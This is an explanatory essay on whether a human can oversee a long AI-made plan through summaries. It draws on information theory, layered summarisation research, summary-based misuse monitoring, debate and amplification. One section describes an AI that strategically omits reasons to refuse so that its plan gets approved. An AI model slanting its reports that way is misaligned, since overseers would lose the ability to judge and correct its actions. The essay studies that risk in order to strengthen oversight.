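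The number of heads is sufficient only because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. In the hospital's plan, the fault is the order of steps 640 and 702, so a list of the agent's planned actions that doesn't show when each one happens is not sufficient for the director's decision.

A summary may also be good enough even if it is imperfect. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given average error. Whoever applies the theory chooses what counts as an error. Describing 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, takes 1,000 bits if all must be right, about 919 if one in a hundred may be wrong, and about 531 if one in ten may be. If the director counts only wrong decisions as errors, one bit is enough for a plan of any length, because her answer is yes or no.

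### A thousand bits or one

Suppose the hospital's plan is equally likely to include or omit each of 1,000 details, and any of them could be a reason to refuse. An agent that doesn't know which details the director objects to has to report on all of them, which takes 1,000 bits, because any detail it left out might be the one that mattered. An agent that knows exactly what she objects to can use a single bit to tell her whether there is a reason to refuse.

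A thousand bits would fit on one sheet of paper as ticks and crosses, but the director would also need to know what each mark stood for. At ten words per mark, the explanations would run to 10,000 words and take forty-two minutes to read at average speed.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Bits it must send |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which details matter | 1,000 |
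| Which state of each detail is normal, in a plan with three exceptions | about 30 |
| Which 20 details matter, but not how she weighs them | 20 |
| Exactly what she would refuse | 1 |

Except in the second row, the agent can shorten its report to the extent that it already knows the director's values. In the second row, the report can be shorter because the agent and the director share an idea of what is normal. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) points out that a description can be short if its language lets the absence of something go unmentioned. For example, Mother Hubbard could report a bare cupboard without listing everything it might have held. If the director and the agent both expect every department to have a backup, the agent only has to name the departments that lack one.

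A reviewer may object to a routine step, though. Deleting old records at the end of a migration is normal, so an agent that reported only unusual steps would leave out the deletion in step 640.

A single-bit summary also has a drawback. If an agent could always send the right bit, it would already know what the director would decide, so her approval would add nothing to its judgement. A longer summary gives her something to judge, so she can catch the agent's mistakes about what she wants.

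### Can the agent ask?

The agent could ask the director what she objects to instead of guessing. If she can name twenty of the 1,000 possible objections, at ten bits each, her list takes 200 bits and the agent's reply takes one. She can make the list before the plan exists, and may be able to reuse it for the next one.

Computer scientists have worked out how much such conversations can help by studying the set disjointness problem, in which two people each hold a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether the lists share an item. Here, the director's list contains the details she would refuse, and the agent's list contains the details in the plan. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (Sağlam and Tardos, 2013) recounts that, with a catalogue of m items, the two must exchange a number of bits proportional to m in the worst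 case, even if they talk back and forth and accept an occasional wrong answer. So asking questions does not help much in general.

If each list has at most k items, the director and the agent need to exchange only a number of bits proportional to k, however large the catalogue. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson found a method for this. Both sides hold the same long series of random selections from the catalogue, each containing about half of it. The director points to the first selection that contains all her objections, which takes about twenty bits if she has twenty. The agent crosses every item outside that selection off its own list, which removes about half of its items if the lists have nothing in common. The agent then points to the first selection that contains all its remaining items, the director shortens her list in the same way, and they continue taking turns. If the lists shrink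 to nothing, she has no reason to refuse. If they stop shrinking, they almost certainly share an item. With twenty items each, the exchange takes roughly sixty bits. Sağlam and Tardos refined the method so that it needs far fewer rounds and makes mistakes much more rarely.

A director can decide on a long plan quickly if her list of firm objections and the plan's list of unusual features are both short. The method also assumes that she can list her objections in advance, but she might not think of "never delete before checking" until she sees a plan that deletes something without checking first.

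An agent that has only a rough idea of the director's objections can still do well in some cases. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) studies a sender who knows only approximately what the receiver wants to work out. The receiver also has information of her own, as the director has about her wards. If the sender's information and the receiver's are statistically independent, the message is longer by only a constant factor than if the sender knew the question exactly. The error rate rises by at most twice the rate at which the sender's version of the question and the true one give different answers, plus a margin that a longer message can shrink. If the agent were wrong in 5% of cases about what the director would refuse, her error rate might rise by a little over ten percentage points.

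The hospital may be a less favourable case, because the plan and the director's knowledge concern the same building and patients. Ghazi and colleagues constructed an example in which the sender and receiver hold closely related information, and one bit is enough if the sender knows the question exactly. If the sender knows it only approximately, the two must exchange a number of bits that grows with the square root of the length of the input, and further rounds of conversation do not avoid this. The example is artificial, so it proves only that a small misunderstanding can greatly increase the communication needed, not that it usually does.

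They also showed that having both sides agree on the question beforehand does not always solve the problem, because reaching that agreement can take more communication than sending the whole input. For the director, telling the agent precisely what she would refuse could take longer than reading the plan.

Random choices that both sides can see are important to the favourable result because they keep the difference between the two versions of the question from falling where it does most harm. Ghazi and Sudan (2017), in *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication*, showed that if each side makes its random choices privately, the message can grow with the length of the input, although very slowly, but that imperfectly shared randomness is good enough. They also remark that people manage short conversations every day without knowing which parts of their own knowledge matter to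 the other person, and that mathematics mostly cannot yet explain how.

### Does summarising turn into value learning?

The thousand-bit example suggests that an AI may need more than a rough idea of its principal's values, even if it asks before acting. When an AI leaves a fact out of a summary, it is in effect judging that the fact would not change the principal's decision. An AI that cuts a plan from 100,000 words to 1,000 makes that judgement about almost everything in the plan, and it cannot judge well without knowing what the principal cares about. On this argument, an AI must learn what its principal values before it can even ask for approval of a long plan, so intent alignment turns into value learning.

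Knowing what someone would want to be told is a narrower task than knowing what is best. The agent can include facts that turn out not to matter. If the director spends fifteen seconds on each item, she can consider eighty in twenty minutes. The agent then has to rank the crucial fact in the top 80 of 1,000, which is much easier than deciding correctly for her. It needs to know that she would want to hear about a week without the old records, but not whether she would accept that in return for a cheaper migration.

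Christiano draws a related distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious extreme, an AI learns a person's very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, while at the narrow extreme it learns what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He thinks the ambitious version is very hard because people are often unsure or inconsistent about such large questions, and he doubts there is always a single answer to what someone wants.

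Christiano thinks the narrow version can do more than it first appears to. For example, he says an AI could learn this way that a person wants to remain in effective control of the AI systems they use. The director's wish to hear about any step the hospital cannot undo is a good example of such a goal. An AI can also keep asking its users questions as circumstances change. But Christiano admits that people will eventually want AI to make plans they would never have thought of, and that it isn't clear whether this is possible without the ambitious version.

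*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term a little differently, for methods that produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain but are not expected to do so in new situations. That limit matters for a hospital that moves its records only once, because an agent might know from other migrations what directors usually ask about and still miss what is unusual about this one.

Critics doubt that an AI can learn the narrow goals without the deeper ones. People are good at working out what a colleague is trying to do largely because they already have a fair idea of what other people ultimately care about. In a new situation, an assistant could hardly tell whether a spare copy of the old records was worth a delay without knowing roughly what the hospital uses records for. A possible answer is that the AI could have the same background knowledge but use it only to interpret requests,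 as an assistant does without adopting the boss's aims.

I think this answer means accepting part of the first argument. To summarise a long plan well, an agent needs a broad model of its principal's values, because any part of the plan could affect any of them. But the model can be approximate, and it doesn't have to settle how she would trade one value against another. This is more than an AI needs to arrange an appointment and much less than it would need to carry on her life's work.

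Having the AI ask questions also solves only part of the problem, because questions use up the same twenty minutes and the agent has to know which ones are worth asking. A good question can settle many details at once. If the director says she will accept no step that the hospital cannot reverse, she has dealt with every deletion in the plan. But if she answers "it depends", she still needs the details.

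Knowing a person's values doesn't make an agent honest, so learning those values can't replace intent alignment. An agent that can tell which facts would make the director refuse can also tell which ones to leave out to get her signature. The same knowledge would improve both an honest summary and a misleading one, which strengthens Wei Dai's concern about manipulation.

The reply from narrowness is weakest when facts matter only in combination. A plan of 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs of steps, so a list of eighty pairs would cover about one in 6,000. An agent that picked steps for their individual importance might leave out steps 640 and 702, since each looks ordinary by itself. A summary can safely leave out most pairs only if the steps in most pairs have little to do with each other.

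### Rooms and thermometers

Simon argued that many complex systems have this property. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after several hours the temperature within each room has evened out, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

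Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon's general point was that each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period depends on them only through their overall state, such as a room's average temperature.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando had set out the mathematics a year earlier, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). In a table of how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, with each room's cubicles next to one another, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon and Ando showed that one can treat such a system as a set of independent parts, plus a much smaller system with one variable for each part.

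*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the result for tables of probabilities, in which each entry is the chance of moving from one state to another in one step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances after two steps, and so on. After fairly few multiplications, the rows within each diagonal block (the entries for moves within one part of the system) become nearly identical, so where the system started within a part no longer matters. All the rows match only after many more multiplications, and then the starting part no longer matters either.

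Suppose that temperature differences inside a room halve every hour, while differences between rooms shrink by 1% an hour. After seven hours, less than 1% of the differences inside rooms remains, but 93% of the differences between rooms does. After 300 hours, about 5% of the differences between rooms remains. Before the seventh hour, one reading per room would be misleading. For most of the twelve days after that, one reading per room describes the building very well, while a single reading for the whole building would not. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* describes this period as a window between two times, and notes that the approximation seems quite robust when the window is long.

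*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the approximation's error is roughly proportional to the strongest coupling between parts. One strong link between two rooms, such as an open door, can therefore spoil a description that is accurate for every other pair.

The choice of parts matters as well. In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) simulated a standard test model of a power grid, made of three copies of a smaller grid with a few connections between them. Replacing one copy with a single combined value barely changed how the rest of the grid behaved, but combining an arbitrary group of nodes gave badly wrong results. Yu and colleagues also point out that the original theorem requires every element to belong to exactly one part, and every part to settle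 internally before influences leak out of it. Large, varied networks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Two steps in different departments

The theorem applies to systems of equations, not plans, so it offers the hospital a guide but no guarantee. Suppose the 1,000 steps belong to twenty departments with fifty steps each. The order in which the pharmacy converts its own files matters a lot to pharmacy staff, but ward staff only need to know when the pharmacy will go offline and when it will be back. The agent could describe each department with five figures: the start time, the hours offline, the number of records moved, the number that failed to match, and the cost. The director could read all hundred figures in about eight minutes, at five seconds each.

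This summary would ignore most of the relations between steps, since 475,000 of the 499,500 pairs (95%) run across departments. If steps in different departments interact only through those five figures, the director loses almost nothing by ignoring the rest of the detail about these pairs.

Suppose the deletion at step 640 belongs to the records office, and the allergy check at step 702, which needs the old records, belongs to the pharmacy. The records office's figures would show that it had moved everything on time, and the pharmacy's part of the plan would include a check, as it should. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the director would approve a plan that makes the check impossible. Giving each department's steps to a different checker wouldn't help if neither checker saw the other's steps.

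Simon observed that an outline can show the relations among its main parts and within each part, but not the details that link a small piece of one part to a small piece of another. Those details are likely to be lost. How often real summaries lose them has to be measured.

The pair breaks the approximation because the link between the two steps is as strong as any link inside a department, and it never fades. A warm room cools as heat leaks through the walls, but the hospital cannot recover from the deletion by waiting. Mathematicians have extended Simon's result to more complicated systems, provided that the effects of disturbances on the parts fade quickly.

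The agent could divide the plan by the data each step uses instead of by department. Both steps would then fall under "allergy records", and a summary of that part would probably show that the deletion comes first. But this division would separate other related steps. For example, the same nurses may be due for training on two systems at the same hour, and a summary by department would show that conflict more readily. Yu and colleagues' method lets an element belong to several parts at once, and a summary could similarly list step 640 under every department that still needs the old records.

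Simon was not sure whether people understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact only weakly, or whether it looks that way because they fail to notice whatever is not. A director with summaries from twenty departments would have the same difficulty, because she could not tell from them whether the departments were independent.

A simple program could check this for her if the agent recorded what each step reads, changes and deletes. It could go through all 499,500 pairs in a moment and flag any deletion that comes before a step that needs the deleted data. It would catch steps 640 and 702. It would miss any dependency left out of the record, which would be kept by the same agent that put those two steps in the wrong order.

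## How much do layered summaries lose in practice?

To make a layered summary, a program cuts a long text into pieces and an AI summarises each one. The AI then summarises those summaries in groups, repeating until the result is short enough to read. Every summary links to the text it summarises, so a reader can open any part and trace it back to the original.

A program could cut the hospital's 1,000 steps into 100 pieces of ten steps, each about 1,000 words long. The AI reduces each piece to a 100-word summary, which produces a middle layer of 10,000 words. It then reduces each group of ten summaries to a 100-word paragraph, which produces a top layer of ten paragraphs and 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the director reads the top layer in four minutes. She has sixteen minutes left, enough to read 40 of the 1,000 original steps at 100 words each.

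She reads 5,000 words in total, the same as if she had read only steps 1 to 50, but she chooses her 40 steps after learning something about the whole plan. Each step gets only about ten words in the middle layer and one word in the top layer, though, so the page she reads first leaves out most steps. If nothing on that page suggests a problem with step 640, she has no reason to open it, and if she opened 40 steps at random, she would have a 1 in 25 chance of seeing it.

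### Small losses in two layers

Suppose a plan is summarized in two layers, and each layer independently keeps each decision-relevant detail with probability 0.95. A detail then survives both layers with probability 0.95², or about 90%. If the plan contains ten such details, all ten reach the top layer with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each layer to keep each detail with probability of about 0.997.

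If any one of the plan's ten serious faults would make the director refuse it, she will almost certainly refuse, because only one has to reach her. But if she sends the plan back for changes, the agent fixes the nine faults she knows about and the tenth goes through. A plan with only one serious fault is riskier still, because about one time in ten she would see no reason to refuse it.

The 36% figure depends on each layer dropping details independently, and real summarisers probably don't work that way. An AI that treats warnings from nurses as minor will drop all of them together. In the extreme case, where each layer keeps all ten details 95% of the time and otherwise loses all ten, the chance that they all reach the director rises from 36% to 90%. She still misses about one detail in ten on average, but the losses come in batches. Asking the same AI for another summary would then help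 little, because it would probably lose the same batch. Losses in successive layers may also be linked. The top layer can easily cut a fact that the middle layer mentions only in passing, so its chance of keeping each detail may be lower than 0.95.

The calculation also treats each detail as a separate fact, but the plan's fault is the order of two steps. Step 640 falls in the 64th piece and the seventh paragraph, and step 702 in the 71st piece and the eighth paragraph, so the AI never sees both steps together while summarising. Many current models can take in 100,000 words at once, so an AI could write the top page directly from the plan. That would remove one layer of loss and let the AI see both steps together, though seeing both did not help the agent that wrote the plan.

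### Novels and scientific papers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarize whole novels in layers. They wanted a way to supervise an AI on work that takes people too long to judge. They trained the model on summaries that people had written and on people's comparisons of its attempts. Reviewers could assess the summary of a short section, or a summary of summaries, without reading the book. The model's summaries were sensible overall but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books.

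In *BooookScore* (2023), Yapei Chang and colleagues compared layered summaries of 100 recent books with summaries that an AI wrote by reading from start to finish and revising as it went. The layered summaries were more coherent but less detailed. This is a problem for an approver, because a coherent summary is easy to trust even when it is incomplete.

For *FABLES* (2024), Yekyung Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books to check 3,158 claims from AI summaries of 26 novels. About 90% of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were faithful to the book, compared with roughly 70% to 80% for the others. The summaries also left out important events and gave too much weight to the ends of the books. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the researchers needed people who had read the whole book to find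 the errors, because AI raters were bad at detecting false claims, and nobody at the hospital has read the whole plan.

Summaries can also overstate what the original text supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the scientific texts they came from. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not fade.

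When layered summaries lose important information, the cause is often a small omission. If a trial conversion at the hospital moved allergy records correctly on two wards, a summary that omits "on two wards" makes the plan sound much better tested than it is. A second summary written from the first can't restore that limit.

### Summaries as a monitoring tool

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic uses two layers of summaries to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. An AI first summarises each exchange with a user, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. These summaries record what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The AI then summarises hundreds of them together, usually from a single user, and cites examples that a human reviewer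 can open.

Layered summaries can reveal patterns that no single piece shows. One request to click a button on a website may be a harmless test, while a long series of them from one account may be a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The method suits patterns that repeat many times, so it is less suited to catching the hospital's misplaced deletion, which happens once.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the short summaries with the original exchanges. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether the use was harmful. If an AI summarised the plan's 100 pieces equally well, and the failures were independent, there would be only a 13% chance that all 100 summaries were complete enough. This estimate is rough, because the raters worked for the company that built the system and had a narrower question to answer than the director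 does.

Sumers and colleagues found the upper layer's quality harder to measure because its summaries contain more abstract inferences. Their reviewers read the upper summary first. If it pointed to misuse, they opened the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Checking the exchanges catches false alarms, but if the upper summary left out the misuse, a reviewer would have no reason to look further. A director who opens only the steps that seem worrying can likewise miss problems that the summary leaves out.

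### Judging an agent's work from a summary

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when they read an account of its work. The agent browsed the web to answer questions or complete small tasks. Each of the three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, an agent was asked to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate. Participants could read the full record of the agent's steps, but found it long and repetitive.

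The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions, the second was a short text with links to screenshots, and the third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Form of summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
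|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The numbers are small, and each form came with its own questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The outline of sensible steps reassured them, but the agent had made its mistakes in carrying out those steps. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a user who sees only a high-level plan before approving it cannot catch an error in its low-level details.

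In the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links into the agent's full record. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original one. Their accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference that could easily be chance. The reported averages imply that they accepted eleven of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

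The new interface did make people more confident in their mistakes. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the cause was the green ticks beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The ticks came from the agent's own record, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

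Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), where 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a good deal. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

Governments condensed long documents for busy decision-makers well before AI could. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It was about 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, which encouraged readers to rely on its opening judgements. The CIA released a public version one week before Congress was to vote on the use of force.

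The agencies disagreed about some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and others thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets, which is what US investigators concluded after the war.

The full estimate set out these dissents at length. A short summary for the president named both agencies that disagreed about the tubes, but it weakened the State Department bureau's dissent on the wider question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

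The public version lost more. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the declassified parts of the original. The public version said that "some" analysts disagreed about the tubes but did not identify the agencies. It also dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" became a plain statement that Iraq had continued them. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the same kind of overstatement in AI summaries.

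The unclassified version also left out a box showing how confident the agencies were in each main judgement, and their admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programme. Only the classified text showed that they had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons.

Secrecy explains some of the cuts, and a few made the public version less alarming. One removed an estimate that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents. But Carnegie argues that other changes appear designed to heighten the sense of threat. A faithful summary would still have contained mistakes, since the agencies' main conclusions were wrong, but it would have shown members of Congress that two of the bodies best placed to judge disagreed.

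### The slide about Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program for much smaller debris. They had only recently taken over this work from a more experienced team. Crater predicted that the foam could break through the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage, and mission managers concluded that the foam did not threaten safety. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

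The engineers had summarised their analysis on slides. The title of one, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", referred to the choice of test models, but it sounds as if the real damage would be milder than predicted. The last line on the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The piece was about 640 times larger than anything the tests covered, although later analysis reduced this to 400.

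The slide included the decisive fact, but ranked it lowest. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique appears in the official accident report, counted six levels of hierarchy in the slide's eleven short sentences. He suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

The next layer of summary left out more. The engineers briefed the mission's technical support staff for 40 minutes. The management team then spent three minutes on the subject during a longer meeting, with little discussion of the assumptions. A senior manager who heard only the three-minute version got the conclusion without the reasons to doubt it.

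A better slide might not have saved the crew, because the managers already believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle and had not pursued the engineers' requests for photographs of the wing. The accident investigators saw a general pattern in which information becomes shorter and simpler as it moves up an organisation and loses weak signals on the way.

### When the summariser wants a yes

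An AI can leave out a detail honestly, because it misjudges what the director cares about or runs out of space. It can also leave one out because approval benefits it. Its aims may differ from hers, or training that rewarded approved plans may have led it to omit awkward facts without anything we would call a motive.

An average completeness score can hide whether a summary omits the details that matter most to the decision. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 details, ten of which are reasons to refuse it. An honest AI that drops 5% of the details at random loses fifty, including on average only 0.5 of the ten reasons to refuse. An AI with an interest in approval could drop just those ten. A rater checking for completeness would give the honest summary 95% and the slanted one 99%, but the director would refuse the plan after reading the honest summary and approve it after reading the slanted one.

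A better check is whether the omissions favor approval or refusal. If someone compared many summaries with the full plans and found twenty omitted facts that mattered, an even-handed AI should have left out reasons to approve about as often as reasons to refuse. If seventeen of the twenty were reasons to refuse, chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in 800.

But a lopsided result does not prove bad intent. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested had nothing to gain from exaggerating scientific findings, yet they tended to drop the limits and caveats. In a plan, limits and caveats are mostly reasons to hesitate, so even an honest AI may produce summaries that lean towards approval. The director needs protection from this bias whatever its cause.

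### Protecting the details that matter

One protection is a set of fixed headings that every layer must include, such as irreversible steps, untested assumptions and dissent. The agent would copy these entries directly from the plan, so they would not go through two rounds of loss. If thirty steps were irreversible and each entry took twenty words, the director could read the list in under two and a half minutes. If a heading had no entries, the agent would have to write "none", because that is a definite claim that someone can check.

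The classified Iraq estimate had something like this in its box of confidence levels, but the public version left the box out. A heading protects a detail only if nobody can remove the heading from a later layer. It also covers only the kinds of trouble someone anticipated. Step 640 would appear under irreversible steps, but the director might still mistake it for routine cleanup unless the entry also listed the later steps that need the old records.

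Links to the source text protect less than they seem to, because they let the director check statements in the summary but don't reveal facts it omits. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because there was supporting evidence for everything they had thought to check. Reading a few steps chosen at random, as Anthropic's reviewers did with exchanges, at least keeps the summary from determining which steps the director reads.

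Links may be more useful to another AI that looks for what the director should see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, using records of 100 real coding sessions. Each record stopped just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and the model had to identify that decision. In one illustration, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

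With the raw record, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 at identifying the right decision. Sun and colleagues then used a program to group related evidence and link each item to its source. Seven of the eight models improved slightly, and the best reached 0.52. All eight got better at finding the evidence. The director could use a model that finds about half of these decisions as an extra check, but she couldn't rely on it as a filter. The test may also be easier than her problem, since it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

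The hospital could also ask a separate AI to search the full plan for reasons to refuse it and summarize those, instead of condensing everything evenly. Akbir Khan and colleagues found encouraging evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People who had not read a story answered questions about it after two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the story. But each question had two possible answers, and the models knew what they were arguing about, while an AI that reads the hospital's plan has to find the fault before it can argue about it.

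If the two AIs each kept a given fact 90% of the time, the rate used earlier, and their omissions were independent, both would miss it only about 1% of the time. Two copies of the same model would probably do worse, because they tend to overlook the same things. They may also share an interest in approval if the same training produced both.

A 500-word case against the plan would take the director two minutes to read. Together with the top layer and the list of irreversible steps, it would use about eight and a half of her twenty minutes and leave time to open 29 steps instead of 40. That is worthwhile if it leads her to step 640. However, an AI told to object will find something wrong with every plan, even good ones. If the director reads an alarming case against each plan, she may learn to ignore it, as users of coding agents learned to click through permission prompts.

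## Can many people each check a piece of the plan?

The hospital could keep the plan at its full length and divide the checking among many people. This is decomposition, splitting a plan or question into parts that different people or systems check separately. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes per step, which is 50% faster than the rate that worked well for code inspectors. One person would need about 33 hours to check all 1,000 steps. Fifty people checking 20 steps each would finish in 40 minutes, and 200 people checking five steps each would finish in ten.

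The work still takes 33 person-hours. Dividing it among many people therefore helps a director whose plan is too long or whose deadline is too close, but not one who receives too many plans. At ten such plans a day, the hospital would need about 42 full-time checkers.

### A person who can consult copies of herself

AI researchers took up decomposition as a way to supervise work too large for one person to judge. Paul Christiano described an idealised version in 2016. In it, Hugh, the overseer from Christiano's earlier example, answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

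If the hospital's director had such a machine, she could give each of ten copies of herself a tenth of the plan. Each copy would divide its share among ten more, so that after three rounds 1,000 copies would each look at one step, and the director would read only ten answers.

The scheme works only if people can split hard thinking into small tasks that someone could do without seeing the overall problem. Ought, a non-profit research lab, named the study of this question "factored cognition." Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a May 2018 talk that explains why this research matters for AI alignment, and several programs for splitting a question into smaller and smaller ones.

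*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method that trains an AI to stand in for copies of a person. The person breaks a question into subquestions, asks the current AI each one, and combines the replies into an answer. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies. This second model and the AI then answer many new questions together, and the AI trains on the results until it can produce such answers alone. The process then repeats with the improved AI.

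At first the AI's replies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. Beth Barnes, who worked on these ideas at OpenAI, told AXRP that the second model in the series imitates a tree of helpers two levels deep, and that further rounds should approach the whole HCH tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

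Christiano and colleagues had problems like the director's in mind. One of their examples is working out what could go wrong in implementing a hundred-page design document. The person never reads the whole document, but opens small parts of it as needed.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real problems.

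### Half a million pairs

Somebody has to compare steps 640 and 702 to find the fault in the hospital's plan, so checking every step separately would miss it. Comparing all 499,500 pairs of steps at a minute each would take 8,325 hours, which is about four years' work for one person and more than four weeks' work for fifty. Doubling a plan's length roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

If the checkers compared only steps within the same department, they would have 24,500 pairs to check, which would take 408 hours. They would also miss the pair that matters, because its two steps are in different departments.

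AI models could compare the pairs much faster, but their mistakes would then be the obstacle. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand would send the director about 500 false alarms, which would take her more than eight hours to check at a minute each. To send her only ten, it could wrongly flag at most one harmless pair in 50,000.

Checking every pair of steps would still miss some conflicts. For example, if three wards each plan to borrow laptops from a pool that can supply only two wards, any two of the requests can be met, but not all three. Checking every group of three steps in the plan would mean checking about 166 million groups. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar point about evidence in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), warning that groups of research papers can depend on one another even when no two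 of them are correlated.

### Getting the findings to the top

The checkers' findings also have to reach the director. Suppose 1,000 checkers take one step each and every manager reads ten reports. The hospital then needs 111 managers in three layers, with 100 directly above the checkers, ten above those and one at the top. If reading a report takes as long as checking a step, each manager reads for twenty minutes, and the top manager finishes 62 minutes after the checkers start. The managers together spend 37 hours, more than the checkers do. Each layer also condenses what it receives, so details are lost.

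Most of the reports would list no faults, and a manager could read those in seconds. But a manager who passes on only the faults would pass on nothing about steps 640 and 702, because neither checker would have found a fault.

The economist Roy Radner worked out how fast such an organisation could be in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). His workers add up a list of numbers. Each addition takes one unit of time, whether the number comes from the list or is a colleague's subtotal. If N numbers divide evenly among P workers, the shortest possible time is

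N / P + log₂ P

with the logarithm rounded up. N / P is the time the workers need to get through the list. The logarithm is the time they need to merge their subtotals, because each round of merging halves the number of people who still hold one.

Fifty workers need 20 + 6 = 26 units of time to add 1,000 numbers, or 52 minutes at two minutes a unit. Five hundred workers need 11 units, or 22 minutes, and a thousand workers are no faster. Radner's fastest organisations are faster than the three-layer pyramid because the managers add numbers themselves instead of waiting for reports, and some junior workers report directly to people near the top.

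Checking a plan is harder to divide among people than addition, which is unusually easy to share because the total is the same whoever adds which numbers. The verdict on a plan can depend on whether one person happened to see two particular steps.

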